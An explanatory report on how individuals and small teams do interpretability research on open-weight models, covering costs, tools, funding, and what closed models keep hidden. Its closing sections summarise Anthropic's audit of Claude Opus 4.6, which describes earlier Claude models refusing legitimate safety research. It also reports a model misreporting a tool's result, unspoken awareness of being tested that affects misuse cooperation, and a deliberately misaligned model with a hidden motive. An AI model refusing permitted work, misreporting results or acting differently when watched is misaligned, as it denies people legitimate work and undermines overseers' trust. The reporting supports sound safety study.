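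The project needed very little computing power. *Grokking on modular addition* documents a rerun that took about 21 minutes on an L4, a modest data-centre GPU, or roughly three hours without a GPU. But the project is poor evidence for the value of open-weight models, because Nanda trained the model himself, before Pythia or LLaMA came out. In a later review, he says people overrate the specific findings. He values the work mainly as proof that someone can work out a non-trivial algorithm from a trained network.

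Nanda's 2023 follow-up on Othello-GPT depended much more directly on an open release. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained this small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It seemed to keep track of the board. Small neural networks trained on its activations could read the squares with an error rate of 1.7%, but linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%. This suggested that the model didn't represent the board as directions in activation space, which would have been a problem for methods that look for such directions.

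*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that the directions exist but stand for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The model predicts moves for both players, so a black piece is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next, and no single direction can mean "black" on every move. A linear probe that Nanda trained on only one player's moves was almost perfectly accurate. Reversing the direction for one square also changed which moves the model treated as legal, though Nanda calls this the weakest part of the work because he tried it on only a few examples.

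Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours over two and a half days, using TransformerLens. He says the project would have been impossible without Li's weights, data and code. The 20 hours exclude the write-up, which took much longer, and the time he had already spent learning at Anthropic. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later presented the finding in a formal paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023).

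*othello gpt 1* (2025) is probably a better guide to what a less established researcher can do in a short time. It describes 16 hours of work over two days on a 6-million-parameter model that plays Othello on a smaller board. The author found several new linear features and used them to interpret an attention head. The 16 hours also understate the effort, because they exclude an earlier project to replicate the work of Li and Nanda.

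### Sparse autoencoders from small teams

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and three colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, a few months after EleutherAI released those models. They needed open weights because an SAE learns from a model's activations, which they couldn't have obtained through a closed model's API.

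They had GPT-4 describe each feature from texts that activated it, then use the description to predict how active the feature would be on other texts. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, SAE features scored much higher than random directions, the residual stream's own dimensions and the output of two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

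The paper also lists the first five features of one SAE, which gives readers a fairer impression of the typical feature than five chosen for their clarity would. The scores of the listed features range from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a feature that responds mostly to the number 5.

Cunningham and colleagues tested features' effects on the model's output as well as their labels. Removing a feature that responds to apostrophes mainly made "s" less likely as the next token. On a version of the Mary and John task, they tried to make Pythia-410M behave as if the prompt had contained a different name. This took fewer edits with SAE features than with components from principal component analysis, a statistical method. They trained the SAEs for this test on only about 7 million activations, whereas Google DeepMind later used billions of tokens for each of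 its SAEs.

Joseph Bloom, a former computational biologist, made SAEs easier for others to use. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) introduced twelve SAEs, one per layer, with about 25,000 features each. Each took about three hours to train on 300 million tokens. An earlier, larger SAE had taken 20 hours and about $10 of GPU time. At that hourly rate, the full set probably cost less than $20, not counting failed runs. When Bloom replaced GPT-2's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's loss rose from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer.

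Bloom credited much of the speedup to Anthropic's public advice on preventing dead features, which never activate. Within a day, a reader noticed that Bloom had implemented one of the techniques incorrectly. Further tests showed that the SAEs were still quite good, but had fewer dead features partly because they were smaller. Because the code was public, a stranger could find an error that a colleague in a laboratory might have found before publication. That code grew into SAELens, and Neuronpedia generated about 295,000 dashboards from the twelve SAEs.

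Individuals still supply many of the SAEs for recent models. Around August 2026, Neuronpedia's list of releases had 35 entries, 14 of which carried only one or two people's names. David Chanin made five of the 14, and Bloom made two. Andy Arditi also made two, a set for OpenAI's gpt-oss and a collection of features linked to misaligned personas in open-weight models. These three people account for nine of the 14, so the list is better evidence of what a few skilled people can do than of how many people are doing it. People listed under their own names may also have had support, as Hanna and Piotrowski, the Anthropic fellows who wrote circuit-tracer, are listed that way too.

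### Chalnev's activation translator and Anthropic's

In spring 2026, Slava Chalnev published *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which describes nearly the same method as Anthropic's NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that Chalnev developed the method independently and that they learned of this work while preparing their own paper.

Both projects followed from *Activation Oracles*, which makes the coincidence less surprising. Chalnev used that paper's design for the model that writes the text, and four of its authors also worked on Anthropic's NLA paper.

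| | Chalnev | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1 | 20 |
| Main models studied | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 |
| What the training changed | Two sets of LoRA weights | Two copies of the model, one of them cut off at the layer studied |
| First stage of training | About 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations or predicting nearby words | Summaries of texts, written by Claude |
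| Where the activation goes | Added to the model's own activation at layer 1 | Replaces the starting numbers of one token |
| Quality of reconstruction | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 | FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Main tests | Matching, classification and arithmetic | Audits of Claude and of a deliberately misaligned model |

The two reconstruction scores look alike but measure different things. For an activation h and a reconstruction ĥ that both have length 1:

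‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

A cosine similarity of 0.8 therefore means a squared error of 0.4. The FVE is 1 minus this error divided by the average squared distance between the activations and their mean, which can't exceed 1 for activations of length 1. So Chalnev's result would correspond to an FVE of at most about 0.6, the bottom of Anthropic's range. The comparison is rough because the models and layers differ.

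Chalnev's descriptions carried a lot of information. When a reconstruction made from a description was compared with a pool of 1,000 activations, it was closest to the right one 95.7% of the time. But linear probes did better than the descriptions on all six classification tasks. At the last token, for example, a probe identified a text's sentiment 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a language model that read the description. The descriptions were almost useless for identifying a text's language (50.7%) until Chalnev added other languages to the training data, which raised the figure to 78.5%, compared with 99.5% for the probe.

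In the most revealing test, Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and translated the activation at the end into text. When the answer had two digits, the description never gave it correctly. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time, so they contained at least part of the answer, which the translator failed to extract. Chalnev concluded that the translator's training rewards guessing the surrounding text, a weakness that Anthropic's version shares.

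Anthropic was able to test its version on problems that matter for safety. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents using other methods.

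Chalnev could not have completed the first of these investigations even with a better translator, because Qwen3's training data isn't public. The comparison suggests that one person can develop an important method on an open-weight model, but a laboratory has a large advantage in showing what it is good for. Chalnev spends most of the report explaining why the results are disappointing, which is unusually candid for a report on a new method.

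### How much help people had, and how many tried

Most of these researchers acknowledged a good deal of support.

| Project | Open releases it used | People who helped | Money or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda on modular addition | No open model | Chris Olah, Tom Lieberum, Lawrence Chan and others | A regranting programme run by FTX |
| Nanda on Othello-GPT | Othello-GPT's weights, data and code | Olah, Kenneth Li, Martin Wattenberg and David Bau | A personal project alongside a job |
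| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia and the Pile | EleutherAI and MATS | Computing through EleutherAI, OpenAI credits and several grants |
| Bloom | GPT-2 small | Nanda and Arthur Conmy, as mentors | Manifund and Lightspeed Grants |
| Chalnev | Qwen3-8B and the method from *Activation Oracles* | No one named | None named |

The modular addition project shows how much this help could matter. Nanda had done several research internships before joining Anthropic, according to AXRP. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), the formal paper, says the investigation would never have happened without the mentorship he received at Anthropic, especially from Olah. Lieberum had already found that a one-layer transformer was enough and that its activations were strongly periodic, an excellent clue to the algorithm. Nanda also credits Chan with almost all the work of preparing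 the research for an academic conference.

Chalnev comes closest to the popular idea of an independent researcher. Chalnev's Hugging Face profile lists no organisation, though this doesn't rule out a grant or private advice. The profile also includes a copy of Bloom's SAEs from March 2024, a small sign that one person's release can help another get started.

The projects are also connected through Nanda, who carried out two of them, mentored Bloom on a third and created TransformerLens. If much of their success is due to one unusually capable person with laboratory training, we should be less confident that someone else with the same models and tools would do as well.

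Counting authors who call themselves independent wouldn't settle the matter, because the label describes an author's employment, not the resources a project had. In the paper by Bauer and colleagues on better activation oracles, Adam Karvonen's affiliation is "Independent", but the work took place within MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety research with mentors. MATS provided funding and computing power, Nanda was the senior mentor, and Karvonen was also a mentor on the project.

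Failed attempts are harder to find, because someone who spends three months on a model and learns nothing usually doesn't write a paper. The reported working times have the same problem, because people are more likely to publish their hours for a weekend that went well. Nanda called the Othello weekend a "shockingly successful" experiment.

We can't estimate a success rate without knowing how many people tried. Five successes would be a rate of 25% if 20 people tried, but only 0.25% if 2,000 did. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the ICML 2026 workshop, reports that the previous edition attracted more than 600 attendees. A field that size is large enough for many failed projects to go unnoticed, but the attendance figure doesn't show how many attendees worked alone or how many papers they produced.

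Fellowships should have better records, since they know whom they admitted. MATS' page on its summer 2024 programme lists several notable outputs, including work on a debate paper that won an award at ICML and the founding of an organisation for interpretability tools, but these highlights don't show what a typical scholar achieved. To get better evidence, a funder could follow everyone in one cohort, along with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and record what each had produced two years later. It could do the same with grants to individuals, provided it also published the ones that produced nothing useful.

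For now, the cases are good evidence that a person or small team can do valuable work with open models, but weak evidence about how likely any particular person is to succeed. It is also impossible to tell from them how much of the effect came from open weights and how much from mentors and money.

### The people who keep the tools working

Research software needs maintenance long after its release because models and the libraries it depends on keep changing. In 2025, a funding request for TransformerLens on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, sought $10,000 to pay its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, for two months, and $3,000 for Meyer's mentee. One supporter noted that more than 500 public code repositories relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

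Nanda, who was no longer involved in running the library, suggested that Meyer apply and paid for the two months. Nanda declared a conflict of interest because several of his projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded until the end of the year. The money went towards version 3, which lets the library use Hugging Face's own model code. A trial version came out in 2025, but Meyer had to step back before the official release.

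Larson, a software engineer with ten years of experience, took over TransformerLens in February 2026 and finished version 3. Larson had heard about the library from Meyer, a former colleague, and had begun contributing the previous autumn. If Meyer had not known a suitable engineer who wanted the role, hundreds of projects could have depended on a library with no one in charge of it.

Maintenance is cheap compared with much of what it supports. At $5,000 a month, one maintainer would cost $60,000 a year, well under half the rough estimate given earlier for the computing behind the first Gemma Scope. But it is hard to hire someone or plan a major rewrite with two months of funding. A funder who wants to help many researchers at once could do a lot of good by paying for a year or two in advance.

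SAELens also relies on very few people, although many have contributed code. A copy of its documentation lists Bloom and Chanin as the maintainers. Chanin also made several of the most useful recent SAE sets, so a change in Chanin's career could affect both the software and the supply of SAEs.

Neuronpedia began as one person's project too. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy start-up, created it in the summer of 2023. In an early discussion about funding, Lin described being fairly new to AI. The first version, which used data and code from OpenAI, was a game in which people tried to explain what neurons in GPT-2 small responded to. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and about half scored higher than GPT-4's. But Lin decided the game served only one narrow research question, and in early 2024, with direction from Bloom, turned the site into a general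 tool for researchers.

That change shows how someone without a research background can contribute. Lin knew how to build websites, and researchers had plenty of data that was awkward to browse. Engineering time was still limited, so each new collaboration with researchers had to compete for it. Lin's team paused most major changes for about two months in early 2025 to prepare the code for open release, partly so that researchers could add features themselves.

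Neuronpedia's funding has grown but still comes mainly from donors. Lin first received $2,500 through Manifund and a $25,000 grant from elsewhere, then money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing risks from advanced AI. The site's supporters now also include Open Philanthropy, AISTOF and Anthropic. Neuronpedia and SAELens share a donation page under the name Decode, short for Decode Research, an organisation whose founding MATS lists among its 2024 results. A separate organisation, Ashgro, hosts the Decode fund. The donor shown on the page is Chanin, who also contributes his work to SAELens.

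Donors can also disappear. FTX, whose regranting programme supported Nanda's work on modular addition, went bankrupt a few months after he published it. Losing a funder is a bigger problem for a website that runs models for its users than for a finished paper, because the website has bills every month.

### What still depends on the laboratories

Individuals built much of the software, but companies supply most of the models. Of the 40 models that Neuronpedia listed around August 2026, 37 came from companies, including 30 from Google and Alibaba. The other three were two OLMo models from Ai2 and one Pythia model from EleutherAI.

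Companies also supply many of the most advanced tools. Of the nine releases Neuronpedia highlighted, seven came from Anthropic, its fellows or Google DeepMind. Anthropic is both a donor to the site and a major source of the research on it. This doesn't show that Anthropic influences what Neuronpedia publishes, but if the company lost interest in open work, the site could lose money and new material at the same time.

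No company can take back weights that people have already downloaded, so existing models would remain available if companies stopped releasing new ones. Researchers would probably keep finding new uses for them. For example, Neuronpedia added a set of components for GPT-2 small from an outside team in November 2026, seven years after OpenAI began to publish the GPT-2 weights. But anyone who wanted to study how current systems reason would have to wait for a laboratory to release new weights.

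## Studying the largest open models without a laboratory's cluster

Some open-weight models now perform nearly as well as the best closed ones. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company's newest open model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. A model this capable may behave in ways that an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't, so safety researchers have good reason to study its internals. But K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and very few people have a computer that can run it.

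### Memory and rental costs

At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 810 GB of memory. A typical large rented machine has eight 80 GB GPUs, which hold only 640 GB in total, so the model doesn't fit.

The largest models of 2026 have more parameters but store most of them in fewer bits. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a 4-bit format for the model, which preceded K3.1 Pro. At half a byte each, the weights would take 1.4 TB, but *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 TB. Part of the difference comes from scaling factors, one for every 32 weights. The rest probably comes from the parts that Moonshot left uncompressed, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists and which include the attention layers.

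K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with the same number of parameters but much more training after the initial stage. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, carries an 8-bit label, which would mean about 2.8 TB. Such a label can also refer to bytes that each hold two 4-bit weights, in which case the model would need about as much memory as K3. Checking the file sizes before renting hardware would show which is correct.

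Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to 吕 (2026) in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*. *zai-org/GLM-5.3* lists 8-bit weights, so the model needs about 753 GB. According to LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, the two sizes of DeepSeek V4, Pro and Flash, have 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. Most of these parameters are probably stored in 4 bits.

The table converts these sizes into a number of 80 GB H100s, rented eight at a time (or four for V4 Flash). The lower price uses the median of $3.39 per card per hour given earlier, and the higher price uses Amazon's prepaid price of $5.97.

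| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | at least 142 GB | 4 | $14–24 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 16 | $54–96 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 16 | $54–96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | at least 800 GB | 16 | $54–96 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 24 | $81–143 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 1,560 or 2,800 GB | 24 or 40 | $81–239 |

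A week with K3 would cost about $13,700 even at the lower price, compared with $570 for a week with one card. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for K3, presumably for companies with many users. Someone who runs a few prompts at a time can use fewer.

Newer cards make it easier to keep a model in one machine, which avoids the work of linking several. Eight of Nvidia's H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, enough for every model in the table except the two from Moonshot. Moonshot's page for K3 lists a compatible Dell machine with B300 cards, and eight of those have about 2.3 TB. Both cards cost more to rent than H100s.

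Downloading K3 at 1 gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours, and 24 idle H100s would cost about $280 in that time. It's much cheaper to download the weights to rented storage first and start the GPUs afterwards.

DeepSeek V4 Flash is the most realistic of these models for one person. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (official FP8) running across 2x DGX Spark* describes a user running it on two of Nvidia's small desktop computers at 55 to 60 tokens a second on coding tasks. That speed is for ordinary text generation without hooks.

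### Models that send each word to different experts

Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 are all mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same MLP in a given layer. In 92 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, a router instead scores 896 small networks, called experts, and picks 16 of them for each token. Two more experts process every token:

layer output = shared experts' output + sum over chosen experts of g_e × E_e(x)

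Here E_e(x) is the output of expert e, and g_e is a weight that depends on the router's score. K3 also shrinks the activation from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before passing it to the chosen experts, then expands their combined output again.

Each token uses only 104 billion of the model's parameters, about 4% of the total, but the cards have to hold every parameter, as with the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4.

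The router complicates activation patching. Suppose the experts in 16th and 17th place have scores of 0.301 and 0.299. A tiny change to the activation could swap them, and the layer's output would jump because a different network had produced part of it. The patch might then seem important only because it changed which experts were used. To check this, a researcher can record the experts used in the unpatched run, force the patched run to use the same ones, and see how much of the effect remains. Circuit tracing already holds attention patterns fixed in a similar way.

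Studying a single expert also takes a lot of text. If the router used all 896 experts equally, each would process one token in 56, so collecting a million activations from one expert would take 56 million tokens.

Compression causes less trouble for K3 than for a model quantized after training. Moonshot included the rounding in K3's training from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the 4-bit version is the official one, and findings from it apply to the model people use. However, code that expects ordinary matrices can't read the compressed weights directly, and fast software for running such models often can't compute the gradients that several circuit-finding methods need.

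Some recent models also depart from the single residual stream that interpretability tools are built for. Layers in K3 can draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, and DeepSeek V4 uses hyper-connections, which carry several streams in parallel and mix them. Splitting a logit into one contribution per layer therefore takes more care than it does with GPT-2.

K3 also differs in its attention, since 69 of its layers keep a running summary of the text instead of scoring every earlier token. Those layers have no grid of attention scores to inspect. Attention heads at a large scale are probably easier to study in Llama 3.1 405B, which is older and less capable but has a conventional design.

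### Missing tools and enormous autoencoders

TransformerLens 3.0 couldn't split a model across several GPUs at launch. Larson planned to add this within about three months, along with tested support for quantized models. Hugging Face's library can already place different layers on different GPUs, and NNsight can attach to a model loaded that way. But the GPUs then mostly run one at a time, so a researcher pays for all of them while using only one.

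Ready-made features are also scarce at this size. The largest model with SAEs on Neuronpedia's list is Llama 3.3 70B, and making new ones for a bigger model is expensive. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so the two main matrices of an SAE with 131,072 features contain:

2 × 16,384 × 131,072 ≈ 4.3 billion parameters

That SAE covers only one of the model's 126 layers and takes 8.6 GB at 2 bytes per number. Training it in a standard setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 69 GB, which nearly fills an H100 before the language model is loaded. One such SAE for each layer would total about 541 billion parameters, more than Llama 405B has.

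Most of the computation goes into running the language model. Processing 500 million tokens with Llama 405B takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for Gemma 2 2B, this comes to about 560 H100-hours, or $1,900, compared with $13 for Gemma. Stopping at a middle layer would halve the cost, and training several SAEs during one run would split it among them, but one failed run could still use up a small grant.

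Training an SAE on K3 should take less computation, despite the model's size. K3's width is 7,168, so an SAE with the same number of features has only 1.9 billion parameters, and each token takes about a quarter as much computation as in Llama 405B. In practice, spreading the experts over 24 cards would cancel some of that saving. A model as capable as K3 may also need more features.

Simpler methods are much easier to use at this scale. A linear probe on one of Llama 405B's activations has 16,385 parameters, about 260,000 times fewer than the SAE. Patching needs no training, and neither does steering with the difference between two average activations. The main difficulty with these methods is getting access to a running copy of the model.

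### Sending an experiment to NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides that access for free. Northeastern University developed it with funding from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large models running on a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, and users send it experiments written with NNsight.

Suppose someone wants to patch one layer of Llama 405B in the Mary and John task. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the system, the request works like this:

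1. NNsight downloads an outline of the model from Hugging Face, without the weights. If the developer restricts access there, the user needs its permission first.
2. The user writes the patch on a laptop, marks the logit difference as the result to save, and adds `remote=True`.
3. NNsight turns the experiment into a plan and sends it to NDIF as a small file.
4. NDIF passes the plan to the cards that hold Llama 405B. Each group of cards has a slice of the weights and receives the whole plan.
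5. The cards run the model, carry out the patch when they reach the chosen layer, and calculate the logit difference.
6. NDIF notifies the laptop, which downloads the result.

Calculating the score on NDIF's servers greatly reduces data transfer. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream at every layer of Llama 405B takes up about 4.1 GB, while the logit difference is one number. A user who saves every activation will wait much longer for downloads.

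Sending a plan also lets people share one copy of a model. Anthropic's Garcon allowed researchers to run any code, so each researcher needed a separate copy. NDIF accepts a list of defined operations, which it can apply to one person's run without affecting anyone else's. Users can't permanently change the shared weights, so a study that needs a fine-tuned model may have to run elsewhere.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight directly on a machine with four H100s. They patched 32 sentences from the Mary and John task in models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On their own machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size, while NDIF already had the models loaded. The network added a roughly constant delay, and NDIF was faster for models with at least 3 billion parameters. These results come from the people who built the service, and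 waits could be longer when it is busy.

They also tested Petals, which spreads a model across volunteers' computers. Petals was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary runs but much slower for patching, because it had to send activations to the user's computer and back.

### Which models NDIF offers, and to whom

By mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", presumably meaning loaded and ready, and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm". NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J, and NDIF offers to load other models on request, including training checkpoints.

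NDIF's hardware limits which models it can add. Its largest machine has eight H200s with 1,128 GB of memory in total. Llama 405B fits, and so does DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits per weight, but not both at once, which may be why neither is permanently loaded. GLM-5.3 would also fit if the software supported it. Kimi K3 is too large, so NDIF doesn't currently let researchers without a cluster study the most capable open models.

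NDIF's access rules are slightly unclear. *The Fabric* says the computing resources are for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, while *Get Started* says all NDIF's models are open for public use. A solo researcher outside the United States should probably try to register and, if that fails, look for a US collaborator. Anyone can install NNsight, and NDIF's server code is public, so a group with its own cluster could run a similar service. NDIF also has a website, Workbench, for people who don't want to write code.

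NDIF is especially useful for checking whether a finding holds in larger models. Someone could develop a probe or patch on Llama 3.1 8B at home, then run nearly the same code on the 70B and 405B versions. All three have the same basic design, so their parts have the same names and only the layer numbers and sizes need to change. This tests the finding across a fiftyfold range of model sizes without any rental costs.

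### Adding hooks to a fast inference server

Neuronpedia's interp-engine suits people who can rent the hardware and want to use it efficiently. Hugging Face's Transformers library is flexible but slow with large models. Companies instead use inference servers such as vLLM, which process many requests together. According to Lin, standard vLLM gives researchers access only to the residual stream. Interp-engine adds hooks for other activations, including the parallel streams in newer models.

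Lin gives two speed figures for DeepSeek V4 Flash, both relative to Transformers:

- interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput, meaning the total number of tokens processed per second.
- In a demonstration that ran the Jacobian lens while the model wrote text, interp-engine finished about 7 times sooner and produced the same outputs.

The announcement doesn't state the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests used to get these figures, but it links to a file of full results. The gain depends heavily on how many prompts can be run at once, so someone planning a project should find the settings closest to their own.

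In a test without any hooks, reported in Doubleword's company blog post *Throughputmaxxing*, vLLM ran V4 Flash on one machine with four cards and produced 5,856 tokens a second, enough to write a million tokens in under three minutes. It was handling up to 2,048 requests at once, so each one advanced by only about three tokens a second. A researcher with thousands of prompts can benefit from this throughput, but someone examining one prompt by hand will get much less of it.

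A job that took 40 hours with Transformers on four H100s would cost about $540. It would cost about $78 if it ran 7 times as fast, and $14 if it ran 40 times as fast. With either saving, a researcher who had budgeted for a single attempt could also pay for controls and several random seeds.

The demonstration also shows that the Jacobian lens works on a 284-billion-parameter model, whereas the largest model with a ready-made lens in July 2026 had 70 billion. For studying what a large recent model is representing, the lens is probably a better place to start than training an SAE. Lin says the extra speed lets Neuronpedia host larger models and relax its usage limits, which helps people who can't rent four cards.

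### Which models researchers have studied

To measure how far interpretability research lagged behind the best models, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from an earlier review of the field and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing gets 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, and only a small group used models that scored at least 70%.

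A shortage of capable open models explains some of this gap, but many researchers kept using weak models after better ones became available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure difficulties may have been the reason. That is plausible, but it can't be separated in the survey from other reasons, such as GPT-2's excellent tools and long list of published results to build on, or the fact that a small model is often enough to test a new method. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also had to estimate some models' MMLU scores from those of similar models.

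The survey dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it. According to NDIF's home page, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight, but NNsight also runs on a laptop, so this figure doesn't show how many studied large models. A new survey would also need a different threshold. Llama 3.1 8B scores well above 40% on MMLU, so a paper that used it wouldn't count as studying a weak model, even though Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters.

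## What closed frontier models keep out of reach

Outsiders who rent enough hardware can examine the internals of an open-weight model as large as Kimi K3, but not those of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights. They can learn about the internals of these closed models only from the developer or by guessing from open models.

### What an interface returns

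A closed model's provider may return the probability of the output along with the text, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, which is how Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned. Customers can use the fine-tuned model but never receive its weights, so they can't see what changed inside it.

Probabilities are more useful than they sound. If the interface gives them for two candidate answers, A and B, then:

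logit difference = ln(probability of A) − ln(probability of B)

An outsider who sees that a model gives "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4% could calculate the logit difference, about 3.6, which many patching studies use as their score. But they couldn't do the patching itself, which requires overwriting an activation partway through a run. They can only change the prompt, which affects every later activation that depends on the altered word.

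The other methods in common use also need more than an interface provides:

- Probes, SAEs and steering all need activations. An SAE trained on another model won't work, because the two models use different directions even if their activations are the same length.
- An attribution graph needs transcoders for the model's layers, plus its attention patterns and weights.
- An NLA starts as two copies of the model it describes.

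Being able only to sample a closed model's outputs limits even tests of its behaviour. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that sampling can't efficiently cover the vast number of possible inputs, so the results depend on the tester's technique. Researchers call this kind of access black-box, and full access to weights and activations white-box. "Grey-box" is vaguer and can mean token probabilities or some of the activations, so anyone offered it should ask which.

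### What Anthropic found inside Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic examined it with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attribution graphs and a tool that wrote free-form descriptions of activations instead of answering questions. The system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, calls this tool an activation oracle. The later NLA paper describes the same cases.

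In one case, an early version of the model replied in Russian to a despairing late-night message in English that mentioned vodka. It still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the vodka, the apparent cue, to champagne. The tool's descriptions had mentioned Russian several words before the vodka, and an SAE feature for Russia became active at the same point.

The team also searched the descriptions from five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language. The right language appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote in it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. This made the team suspect that half-translated training examples caused the switches. Finding such examples is strong evidence for this explanation, though retraining the model without them would be a firmer test.

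Examining the model's internals also changed how researchers interpreted an error that resembled deception. They gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Some active SAE features related to deception, so the team wondered whether the model meant to mislead the user. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and attended to it more strongly than to the tool's output. Descriptions of deception appeared only after the false report, which suggests that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to misreport the result.

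The audit's figures for unspoken awareness of being tested come from a fairly loose measure. The researchers translated activations from 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if even one description mentioned a test. If the descriptions were independent and only 0.6% of them mentioned a test, about a quarter of transcripts would count:

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26

The percentage depends on how many tokens the researchers sample, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using it only for comparisons. On 50 internal coding transcripts that weren't tests, the rate was 4%, and both flagged conversations were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those the model never wrote that it suspected anything.

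Anthropic also checked whether this awareness affected behaviour. Researchers subtracted the activations for a prompt about an ordinary conversation from those for a prompt about a test, then suppressed the resulting direction. This made Opus 4.6 moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions. Suppressing control directions, from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had much smaller effects. Ordinary tests may therefore slightly understate how often the model would assist with misuse in real use. However, Anthropic notes that the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would do so outside tests too.

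Access to a model's internals often isn't enough. Anthropic tested AI agents on a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. It found that when the agents had no access to the model's training data, NLAs raised their success rate from less than 3% to only 12–15%.

### Which findings an outsider could check

An outsider could repeat some of the behavioural tests on Opus 4.6 while Anthropic offers the model, but the explanations are much harder to check.

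| Finding | What an outsider could do | What they couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Switching languages | Look for it in the released model, though the fault was in earlier versions | The early guess about the user's language, and the training data |
| Misreporting a tool's result | Rig a tool and see what the model reports | Whether the model had already worked out the answer |
| Unspoken awareness of tests | Make a test more realistic, or ask afterwards whether it was a test | What the model represented while it was answering |
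| Refusing to help with safety research | Measure how often it refuses | Which features were active before it answered |

The refusals show how researchers outside and inside an AI company can complement each other's work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that earlier Claude models had refused some of its requests for help with research. Anthropic reproduced the problem, and on its own test the refusal rate fell from around 60% for the earlier models to 14% for Opus 4.6. Evidence from SAE features suggested that when Opus 4.6 refused, it had mistaken a legitimate request for a harmful one.

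Outsiders who run a published prompt may not see the same behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. In Anthropic's runs, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the result doesn't seem to replicate on the public interface, because it depends on exact sampling settings. Outsiders can run the released NLA code on open models, but this tests the method rather than the findings about Claude.

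### How far open models trail closed ones

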